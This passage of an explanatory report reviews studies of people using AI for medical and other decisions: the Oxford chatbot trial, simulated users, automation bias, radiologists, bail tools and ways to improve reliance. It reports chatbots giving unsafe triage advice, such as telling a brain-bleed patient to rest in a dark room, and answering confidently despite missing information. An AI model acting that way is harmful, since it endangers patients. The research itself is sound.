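To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked and sometimes unprompted. One person acting out the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Others asked narrow questions,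 such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the chatbot little room to suggest anything else. One user apparently withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

The models also made mistakes. In two transcripts, the chatbot wrote almost entirely about one term that was not central to the case ("Saudi Arabia" in one and "pre-eclampsia" in the other). In two more, it gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details. One chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

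Two people with the brain-bleed scenario received opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second user could have prevented the error by mentioning the sudden onset, but GPT-4o could also have prevented it by asking. The symptoms the user did report were alarming enough that a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

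The second large loss came when users chose among the chatbot's suggestions. Chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking from the suggestions at random. When a relevant condition came up in a conversation, users named one in their final answer at most about half the time.

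Users had little to guide this choice. When the researchers asked people to justify their decisions, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some people managed the conversation well. For example, when Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

Giving the models more medical knowledge would have done little to help these users name a relevant condition. When the models had all the facts, they already named one in 94.9% of cases, so perfect knowledge could have added only about five percentage points.

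### Why exams and simulated users did not predict this

Developers often measure a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark, that covered the conditions in their scenarios. They then compared each model's score with the results of the people who used it. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

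An exam question leaves out both steps that failed in the trial. Whoever wrote the question has already decided which facts matter and put them into clinical language, and nobody has to read the answer and act on it. The score therefore measures medical knowledge, which was the part of the process that worked best.

The exam format can also change a score by itself. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models each recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 attempts when they could answer freely, but in at most six of 25 when they had to reply with a single letter. Across the 60 cases from the original ChatGPT Health study, free text scored slightly lower than the exam format. But in that study's emergency cases, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the person had to check or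 report. A single-message test cannot score such advice properly, because its value depends on whether the person does the checking.

A simulated user, a language model that plays the part of a person, seems a natural way to test a whole conversation. Bean and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. It read a scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions as the human participants.

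These simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of 300 conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the human results. They were also far too alike, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one.

The simulations also did not show which scenarios would give people trouble. When simulated accuracy in choosing a course of action was ten points higher in one scenario than in another, human accuracy was only two or three points higher on average. Simulated and human accuracy in naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give no reason to think a developer could have found the problem through simulation.

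Research outside medicine suggests why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of AI agents that deal with customers. The simulated users cooperated too readily, wrote much like one another and showed little of the frustration or vagueness of real people, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with humans. Tests with simulated patients that readily describe their symptoms would likewise miss the problems that Oxford participants had when they left out information.

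The error in simulated scores varies with task difficulty, so developers cannot correct it by subtracting a few points from every score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks from the same benchmark with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' scores with simulated users were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to nine points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a test that relies on them could miss failures that affect particular groups. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulated users in coding and writing and reports a large gap between their behaviour and that of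 real users. Combining two simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards closing the gap.

### How far the Oxford result can be trusted

There are good reasons not to apply the trial's percentages to current chatbots. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. The Decoder adds that the researchers used the models without the system instructions that shape a consumer product such as ChatGPT, and did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These are weaker reasons to dismiss the losses in communication, which occurred even though the models nearly always named a relevant condition when given the facts.

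The participants were also acting. They had a written description of their symptoms, which included irrelevant details so that they had to work out what mattered. A real patient has no such sheet but can feel where the pain is, and has a stronger reason to be careful than someone earning £2.25. But a real patient may also be frightened or too ill to type much. Acting could have made the results look either worse or better than they would be with real patients.

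The control group could search the web, as many people would do without a chatbot, which makes the trial more useful for deciding whether to recommend one. However, the trial cannot show whether a chatbot is better than no help at all. AI summaries in search results were still uncommon in 2024, but a control group today would probably be using some AI as well.

The scenarios covered mostly common conditions, for which people already have good sources. As with the orthopaedic physicians, a chatbot may help more with rare diseases, especially if its user knows how to describe a case. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. One case was granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease that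 inflames blood vessels, which 85.3% of students with the model got right, compared with none of those without it.

Medical training does not guarantee that people will perform better with an AI system. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a pilot trial in which student teams made decisions about simulated trauma patients. Teams with a language model were no faster or more accurate than teams without one, and in three of the 18 scenarios every team with the model chose a wrong answer. The researchers suspect that poorly worded questions contributed, though they did not measure this. Members of teams with the model also talked to each other less, often pausing to consult it or read its output.

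### Newer models and models that ask first

Newer systems probably get more of the facts from people, at least when developers design them to ask questions. There is much less evidence that people then make better decisions. None of the studies below repeats the Oxford test, so they cannot show how large the gap is now.

According to TechBriefly (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant misses fewer warning signs than older versions and less often fails to ask for context. OpenAI also had doctors compare the model's answers with physicians' answers across 3,500 representative health conversations, and the doctors rated the model's higher. These ratings do not show what a patient would have understood from the answers or done after reading them.

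Some current models still give advice before they know enough. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 with four scripted patients. Each patient opened with a vague message and revealed the danger later. One wrote that they were throwing up and might have food poisoning. The patient later mentioned having diabetes, skipping an insulin injection and breathing strangely, which suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

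In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Many first replies also asked useful questions, but often alongside the advice, and a patient who feels very ill may stop reading before the questions. None of the models began by asking the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or medication. They were more careful with a patient whose first message mentioned chest pain, so the problem was greatest when the first message sounded harmless.

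Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first. Early home-care advice disappeared from all 12 conversations, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. Once a danger came up in the conversation, the models handled it well. Even without the instruction, they corrected an unsafe plan, such as going to sleep and hoping to feel better, in 8 of 9 conversations. The study is small and involved no real patients, so it shows that the weakness persists but not how often it harms anyone.

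Models can also answer confidently when information is obviously missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gives examples in which a model did this after researchers withheld the second half of a user's last message. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash noticed that the message was incomplete, guessed the rest and gave a definitive answer.

A system built to interview patients can do much better. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 patients who had urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE chose its questions according to what information was still missing. Before suggesting any diagnosis, it summarised what the patient had told it and invited corrections. The researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks after the appointment and found that the final diagnosis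 was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%.

This is good evidence that an AI can collect the necessary facts from real people. It is weaker evidence about whether patients can use the answers safely by themselves. The study had no control group, and clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. A physician watched every conversation and corrected errors afterwards, and the patients then saw a doctor who had access to the transcript.

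Two other Google studies compared an AI that asks for context with a plainer one, using people's own health questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people try both in random order. Participants rated the AI that asked for context as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. In interviews, they valued its questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer.

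*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) assigned 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment to a structured assistant or a plain chatbot. Both ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. Users felt well prepared after 73.8% of the surveyed conversations with the structured assistant and 57.0% of those with the plain chatbot. Clinicians who did not know the study's design judged the structured assistant's preparation comprehensive 67.2% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the plain chatbot's.

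The clinicians' and patients' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a patient feeling prepared is weak evidence that the preparation was good. People abandoned about four in ten conversations with either version. Neither Google study tested whether people chose the right level of care, the measure on which the Oxford participants did no better than the control group.

When an assistant asks people questions, they may even become less careful with its answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement stated in the task. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent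 less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones.

Participants were especially likely to accept an error on a subject the assistant had asked about. In the smart-lock task, for example, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. An answer that respected this preference could still miss the requirement to have the lock installed within a week. Most participants had said they always or often check details when they use AI.

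Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of errors whether or not the assistant asked questions. Their experiment therefore measures how much questions reduce checking but leaves out the main benefit of asking them, which is that a model with more facts should make fewer errors. For a patient with a sudden headache, the benefit of asking how it began could easily outweigh some loss of checking.

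## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Even when an AI has all the facts and gives a clear answer, the user has to decide whether to follow it. In the formula for team accuracy, over-reliance lowers k (how often people keep their own right answers) and under-reliance lowers s (how often they adopt the AI's right answers). Experiments with doctors have found both problems. One group of radiologists gave an AI too little weight on some X-rays and too much on others.

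### Automation bias

People who favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence make two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, for example by ordering a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow. In an *error of omission*, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. The clinician in the first example made omission errors on the five cancers they would have caught unaided.

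Omission errors matter most in screening and triage, where the purpose is to find a few dangerous cases among many harmless ones. They are also harder to catch, because a clinician can examine and reject a wrong mark but has no reason to look again when a mark is missing.

Advice can also mislead people by changing which evidence they collect. A doctor who hears that a patient will respond well to a drug will probably prescribe it, and then sees how the patient does with the drug but not how they would have done without it. A doctor who withholds the drug from patients predicted to respond badly has little chance of discovering that it would have worked for them too.

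### Physicians given wrong patient labels

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The instructions said that an AI had labelled each patient by how sensitive they were to a drug still under development, and each of the two labels applied to half of the patients. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

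The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, patients had a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and a 20% chance without it. In the second, they had a 70% chance either way. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

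| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients labeled "less sensitive" and 11% of those labeled "highly sensitive". At the experiment's recovery rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the "less sensitive" ones. The wrong label caused this difference, but a physician who compared only the two groups' overall recovery rates would have found apparent support for the label. To see the mistake, the physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups, and untreated patients separately.

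The second experiment shows how a useless drug can seem to work. On average, a physician gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and would have seen about 16 of them recover. Six or seven went without it, and about five of those would have recovered too. The recovery rate was the same, but the physician saw many more recoveries with the drug than without it. Vinas and colleagues call this mistake a causal illusion, which is most likely when people use a treatment often and most patients get better anyway. Similar experiments in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* suggest that a plentiful supply of the drug increases the risk, because people then use it more.

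In the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who gave it higher ratings did not follow the labels significantly more than the rest. General attitudes to AI made no significant difference either. A hospital would therefore learn little about which doctors over-rely on the system by asking them how much they trust it.

These experiments do not show that a label from an AI is more persuasive than one from a colleague, because every physician saw labels attributed to an AI. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among anonymous internet users who were not told the labels came from an AI, so the effect may come from labels in general.

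At first, the physicians also had only the label to go on, because the disease was invented and they had no patient histories. Doctors normally have good reason to follow an established classification, and the instructions did not mention whether anyone had tested this one. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been a sensible response to uncertainty. Uncertainty is a weaker defence of the final ratings, because by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, the average physician had watched 19 "less sensitive" patients go without the drug, most of whom would have recovered, and still rated the drug at 47 for that group.

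### When doctors resist wrong advice

Doctors seem to resist bad advice better when they know the disease. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Resistance to the wrong advice increased with clinical experience, and medical students deferred to it more than experienced doctors did on the same task.

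The physicians in the labelling experiments were also experienced, averaging 13 and 11 years in practice. The results may differ because experience protects doctors only if it gives them independent grounds for judging the advice. Someone who has seen hundreds of cases of pneumonia can tell that a suggested diagnosis doesn't fit. Nobody has seen a case of an invented disease, and few doctors have seen many cases of a very rare one. This is a problem because doctors may benefit most from AI on rare diseases, where they are least able to catch its errors.

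Over-reliance may be hard to see in a tool's average results. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises the ALLIANCE trial, in which 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed complex rheumatology cases. They first gave a diagnosis unaided, then consulted either a certified AI system called Prof. Valmed or conventional search tools. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the search tools.

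Physicians with the AI took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those with search tools, and there was no sign of lower accuracy. However, the researchers reported over-reliance and persistent overconfidence. Average accuracy could hide these problems because it combines cases where the AI corrected a doctor with cases where it misled one. A trial of this size could also have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

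### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

People can also fail to use good advice, although over-reliance gets more attention. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system. They read the X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI, trained on about 220,000 X-rays, gave the probability that each abnormality was present but could not use clinical histories.

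The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, who judged every case. They chose this standard because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients whose scans already look suspicious.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet access to its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while access to clinical history did. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and worsened the performance of those who were confident.

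More information should not make anyone less accurate on average if they use it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Their model uses odds, which are the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

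The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its score is when the disease is present than when it is absent. An ideal reasoner gives both terms full weight (b and d both equal 1) and counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own information. The radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways.

They gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (b was lower than d). Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*, and call the opposite, when b is higher than d, *automation bias*.

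The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, an error the researchers call *signal dependence neglect*. Both assessments were based on the same X-ray, and often on the same features of it. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow and then treats an AI prediction based on that shadow as new evidence counts the shadow twice.

An invented example shows how these errors interact. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist reads one patient's X-ray and estimates a 30% chance that the patient has it. The table gives the radiologist's final estimate in two situations.

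| | AI's score | Correct estimate | Treats the AI as independent, full weight | Treats the AI as independent, half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reacted to the same shadow | 30% | 30% | 62% | 46% |
| AI used separate evidence | 1% | 4% | 4% | 11% |

In the first row, the AI's estimate adds no new information. But its 30% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence multiplies the odds by about 3.9 and ends at 62%, even though both initial estimates were below 50%. Giving the AI half weight multiplies the odds by the square root of 3.9 and leads to 46%. In the second row, the AI's estimate does add new information, and the radiologist should accept it in full. Half weight leaves the final estimate almost three times too high.

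Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect by itself cannot make AI assistance harmful, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction. Double-counting evidence can make people perform worse than they did without the AI, especially when its score is in the uncertain middle range, which is where the radiologists lost accuracy.

The causes of under-reliance differ between jobs. Alex Moehring, interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), compares the radiologists with fact-checkers in another experiment, who saw an AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than if they had always accepted its answer, and they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95% confident. Their main mistake was overestimating the value of their own information, whereas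 the radiologists gave their own readings about the right weight but gave the AI too little. Telling the fact-checkers more about the AI's accuracy would therefore not correct their main mistake.

The radiology study used an algorithm published in 2019. Newer systems may be more accurate, but that would not necessarily help, because the problem lay in how radiologists combined their own reading of an image with the algorithm's. A more serious limit for safety is that the main results measure general diagnostic quality, not how many dangerous conditions the radiologists missed.

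#### Tools that people rarely open

People can also lose the benefit of an AI by seldom using it, even if they never reject its advice. *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes a dashboard that showed emergency-department staff which patients were likely to need admission. In a survey of 25 doctors and nurses after four months, around half reported using it rarely and 17% reported never using it. Those who used it did so mostly for logistics, such as counting likely admissions, and less often for clinical decisions.

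The main barriers were practical. Staff had to open the dashboard separately from the electronic health record at the start of each shift. It also gave no recommendations, because clinicians had preferred to avoid extra decision rules. In the formula, a doctor who never opens a tool has an s of 0 and a k of 1, the same as a doctor who reads every suggestion and rejects it. But the two doctors need different remedies, because better explanations or more trust can't help someone who never sees the advice. The survey is too small to show how common the problem is, and it measured reported use of the dashboard, not whether patients were safer.

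### A judge with a risk score

Courts offer a test with real decisions and a direct measure of public safety. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool based on age and criminal history, estimates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends cash bail or a signature bond.

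The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the scores and recommendation. In the other cases, they could still calculate the recommendation and compare it with what the judge decided unaided.

| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
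| Cash bail overall | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |
| Decisions against the recommendation | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

The judge imposed cash bail slightly more often when the tool recommended it and slightly less often when the tool did not. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

It is hard to tell whether these decisions were right, because if the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done after release on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, since the decision determines which outcomes they can see.

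Random assignment solves part of the problem. Because chance determined which cases came with a recommendation, people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond should be equally common in both groups. If the judge gave signature bonds to more of these people in one group, the judge must have required unnecessary bail from correspondingly fewer. Researchers can count the people who received signature bonds and stayed out of trouble, so they can calculate the difference in unnecessary bail between the groups without knowing the rate in either.

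Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the overall error rate did not change. In terms of the formula, the judge corrected some mistakes by following the tool but gave up roughly as many right decisions.

The judge often disagreed with the tool, but the evidence suggests this was not under-reliance. No group in the trial had its bail decisions made by the tool alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, its error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for missed court dates and for new violent crime. The tool was too harsh, recommending cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. A judge who always followed it would have made more mistakes. Researchers therefore can't measure under-reliance by how often a person overrides an AI unless they also know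 who was right.

The overall error rate counts an unnecessary bail requirement and a crime after release as equally bad, which many people would dispute. The results also come from interim data in one county, and some people pay cash bail and go free. Still, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how judges respond to them.

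### Why changing trust across the board does not work

Warning people who over-rely on an AI can help them follow less of its wrong advice, but it also makes them reject more of its right advice. Promoting the AI to people who under-rely on it has the reverse effect.

If a person starts following the AI in an additional share δ of all disagreements, the team gains δ·p01 in accuracy, because the person accepts more of the AI's right answers, and loses δ·p10, because the person gives up more of their own right answers. The net change is δ × (p01 − p10), or δ times the difference between the AI's accuracy and the person's. Following the AI more often therefore helps on the kinds of case where the AI is more accurate and hurts where the person is.

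In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI was better on routine cases and the person was better on dangerous ones. If the person followed the AI in 85% of disagreements instead of 75%, the team would get about seven more routine cases right and miss one more dangerous case. A warning that reduced trust by the same amount would reverse both changes.

The radiologists' errors lead to the same difficulty. In the table of estimates, a radiologist who gives the AI half weight should trust it more when it has separate evidence. But when the AI is repeating what the radiologist has already seen, half weight limits the error from double-counting, and trusting the AI more would raise the estimate from 46% to 62% when the correct figure is 30%.

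A remedy therefore has to help people tell right advice from wrong advice. It must raise either s or k without lowering the other by as much.

### Remedies at the moment of decision

#### Explanations

An explanation could help the user reject bad advice, but it can also make bad advice sound better. The research described by Columbia DBMI found that fluent explanations lowered accuracy by about 21% when the AI was wrong, the largest decline it observed, though physicians were an exception.

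This fits the view that an explanation helps people who can check it. A doctor may notice that the reasoning leaves out a symptom or relies on a test that proves little. A patient may be unable to spot such flaws and may judge the explanation by how well it reads. The pooled experiments described earlier found no overall benefit from adding explanations, although teams did better in studies that combined explanations with feedback. In a product for the public, a persuasive explanation may be a hazard unless it gives the user something specific to check, such as a symptom that would rule out the diagnosis.

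#### Displayed confidence

Confidence scores also have a mixed record. They made no clear difference in the pooled experiments, and the radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities handled those in the middle of the range badly. Short notes about where an AI tended to fail worked better in the experiment with hotel reviews and bird pictures, and could raise both s and k.

Overstating an AI's confidence can sometimes help people more than reporting it unchanged. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes experiments with groups of 50 people on four tasks, such as placing a painting in the right art period or spotting sarcasm. People gave an answer and a confidence level, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. For about half of them, the researchers overstated the AI's confidence, for example, showing 70% as 80%.

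Overstating the AI's confidence raised people's final accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. People often changed their answers when the AI reported 80% or 90% confidence but tended to ignore it at 60% or 70%, even when it was more likely than they were to be right. Overstating its confidence corrected for this under-reliance. The same effect appeared in a second group of participants, from the United Kingdom.

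The method worked because the AI was better than its users at all four tasks. It made people rely more on the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones, so the net change again depends on the difference in accuracy between the AI and its users. If people are better than the AI at a particular kind of dangerous case, exaggeration would probably make them less safe in those cases.

The stakes also affect whether exaggerating an AI's confidence helps. In the earlier example, where a wrong decision carries a penalty of 5, a person who never errs should accept the AI's answer only if it is at least 92% likely to be right. Suppose an AI that is right 85% of the time displays 95%. Accepting its answer then seems to be worth 0.70 but is really worth 0.10, so the false number leads the user to accept the answer when solving the case alone would be worth 0.50. Results from art history are a poor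 guide to whether this would be acceptable in a hospital, and the Stanford researchers caution that exaggeration helps only under certain conditions.

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, the AI can't influence what they look for initially. This should prevent some omission errors, because people have to search the whole scan themselves.

Having people answer before they see an AI's advice does not ensure that they use the advice well. Participants in the Stanford experiments always answered first, and they still gave too little weight to an AI that was better than they were. The ALLIANCE physicians also gave a diagnosis first and improved considerably after consulting the AI, but no more than colleagues who consulted search tools. In one version of the radiology experiment, participants judged 50 patients without the AI and then judged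 them again with it. Across all versions, the experiment found no average gain from the AI.

None of these studies randomly assigned some people to decide first and others to see the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order matters. Someone who has just committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it, which would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. That may improve safety if the AI is weak on the dangerous cases, and reduce it if the AI is strong on them.

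Deciding first would have done little to help the physicians with the wrong patient labels, because they could not tell the patients apart without the labels. They needed to compare, within each group, patients who received the drug with patients who did not. A hospital could make this comparison by assigning treatment at random where doctors do not yet know whether it works, as in an ordinary clinical trial.

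#### Training and feedback

General instruction in how an AI works is not enough to make people use its advice well. Agarwal and colleagues explained to the radiologists how the algorithm worked and how it compared with radiologists in earlier research. The radiologists also saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. At the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, yet the radiologists as a group still gave its output too little weight and counted shared evidence twice.

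The experiment had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented even larger errors. More targeted training could still help. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a radiologist with AI would be the best option for many more patients if radiologists correctly combined their own information with the AI's. Moehring suggests teaching people to reason about probabilities and overlapping evidence, which he describes as hard.

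Feedback has worked when it showed directly whether the AI was right, as in the assembly-line game. The physicians in the labelling experiments also received immediate feedback, 60 times each, but only on whether a patient had recovered. Patients could recover with or without the drug, so one recovery couldn't show whether a label was wrong. To find that out, the physicians would have had to track recovery rates in four groups at once.

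Most feedback in medicine is of this second kind. A patient who gets better after a doctor follows an AI's advice might have got better anyway. To learn from outcomes, clinicians probably need someone to collect the results across many patients and show them how often the AI was right on each type of case.

#### Choosing when to show the advice

Another remedy is to stop giving people advice that they are likely to misuse. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate whether a case with a given AI score should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. They weighed diagnostic quality against the cost of the radiologist's time, which was similar with and without the AI.

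If radiologists were ideal reasoners, the best policy would let the AI decide some cases, such as those where it is very confident, and send all the rest to a radiologist who could see its prediction. With real radiologists, the best policy sends most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction, although most approved products work this way.

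The researchers calculated this policy from experimental data and did not try it in a hospital. Its safety depends heavily on the cases that no person sees. According to Moehring, the AI was particularly helpful when it was confident that a patient did not have the condition. Those cases are tempting to automate, but a rare mistake by the AI in one of them would send a sick patient home. The calculation includes a cost for each missed diagnosis, which a hospital would have to choose for itself.

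Ben-Michael and colleagues offer a way to make such choices using data from a randomised trial. They look for types of case in which people decide better with a recommendation than without one, and would show the recommendation only in those. They also look for cases in which people should always follow the AI. Because nobody can observe what would have happened under every decision, for this second task they assume that the AI performs as badly as the data allow.

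Developers could also train the AI to concentrate on information that the person is not already using, as Moehring proposes. The radiologists' assumption that the AI's evidence was independent of their own would then be closer to the truth. They might still give the AI too little weight, but that error alone would not make them perform worse than they would without the AI.

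## How attention, skill and caution change with use

The formula for team accuracy treats the person's habits and skill as fixed, but both can change with daily use of an AI. If the AI rarely fails, the person may stop looking for its failures, lose practice at the work it does, or take risks they would avoid without it. Each of these changes can make the team less safe even while the AI improves.

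### Attention

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person spends most of the day monitoring a working machine, which is exhausting, and rarely practises the job by hand. When the machine fails, the person has to step in, often in a situation the engineers did not foresee. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the need for training, although it seems to leave people with less to do.

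Researchers call the resulting decline the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. Someone who only monitors a system has fewer chances to learn how it behaves and can lose track of what it is doing. When something goes wrong, they must first work out what state the system is in, and they may not have time. Researchers have used this idea to help explain the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

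Greater reliability can make an AI's remaining failures harder to catch. People find errors less often when they check, so they check less, and they see too few failures to learn to recognize them. The remaining failures may also be less obvious, because developers tend to fix the conspicuous ones first. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and its supervisor catches 80% of them, so 10 get through. If developers cut the errors to 20 but the supervisor now catches only half, 10 still get through.

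#### A model of when people stop checking

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a recruiter who has to decide whether a job candidate is good. An AI gives each candidate a score, from which the recruiter works out the probability that the candidate is good. The recruiter can rely on that probability or study the application, which takes effort C but always reveals the truth. As in the earlier model of a person who either accepts an AI's answer or solves the case alone, the effort is worthwhile only when the AI leaves enough doubt. If a right decision is worth 1, this means a probability between C and 1 − C.

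The table works through the model for a recruiter with an effort cost of 0.2, when half of all candidates are good.

| AI alone correct | Applications the recruiter studies | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | almost 100% |

As the AI improves, the final decisions first get worse, and they recover fully only when the AI is close to perfect. The recruiter has no reason to behave differently, because each improvement saves enough effort to outweigh the extra mistakes. In a safety-critical job, however, most of the harm from mistakes falls on patients or passengers rather than on the worker who has to do the checking.

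The model exaggerates this danger by assuming that a recruiter who studies an application is never wrong, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is unrealistic. If careful recruiters also make mistakes, a better AI can correct more of them.

#### The recruiter experiment

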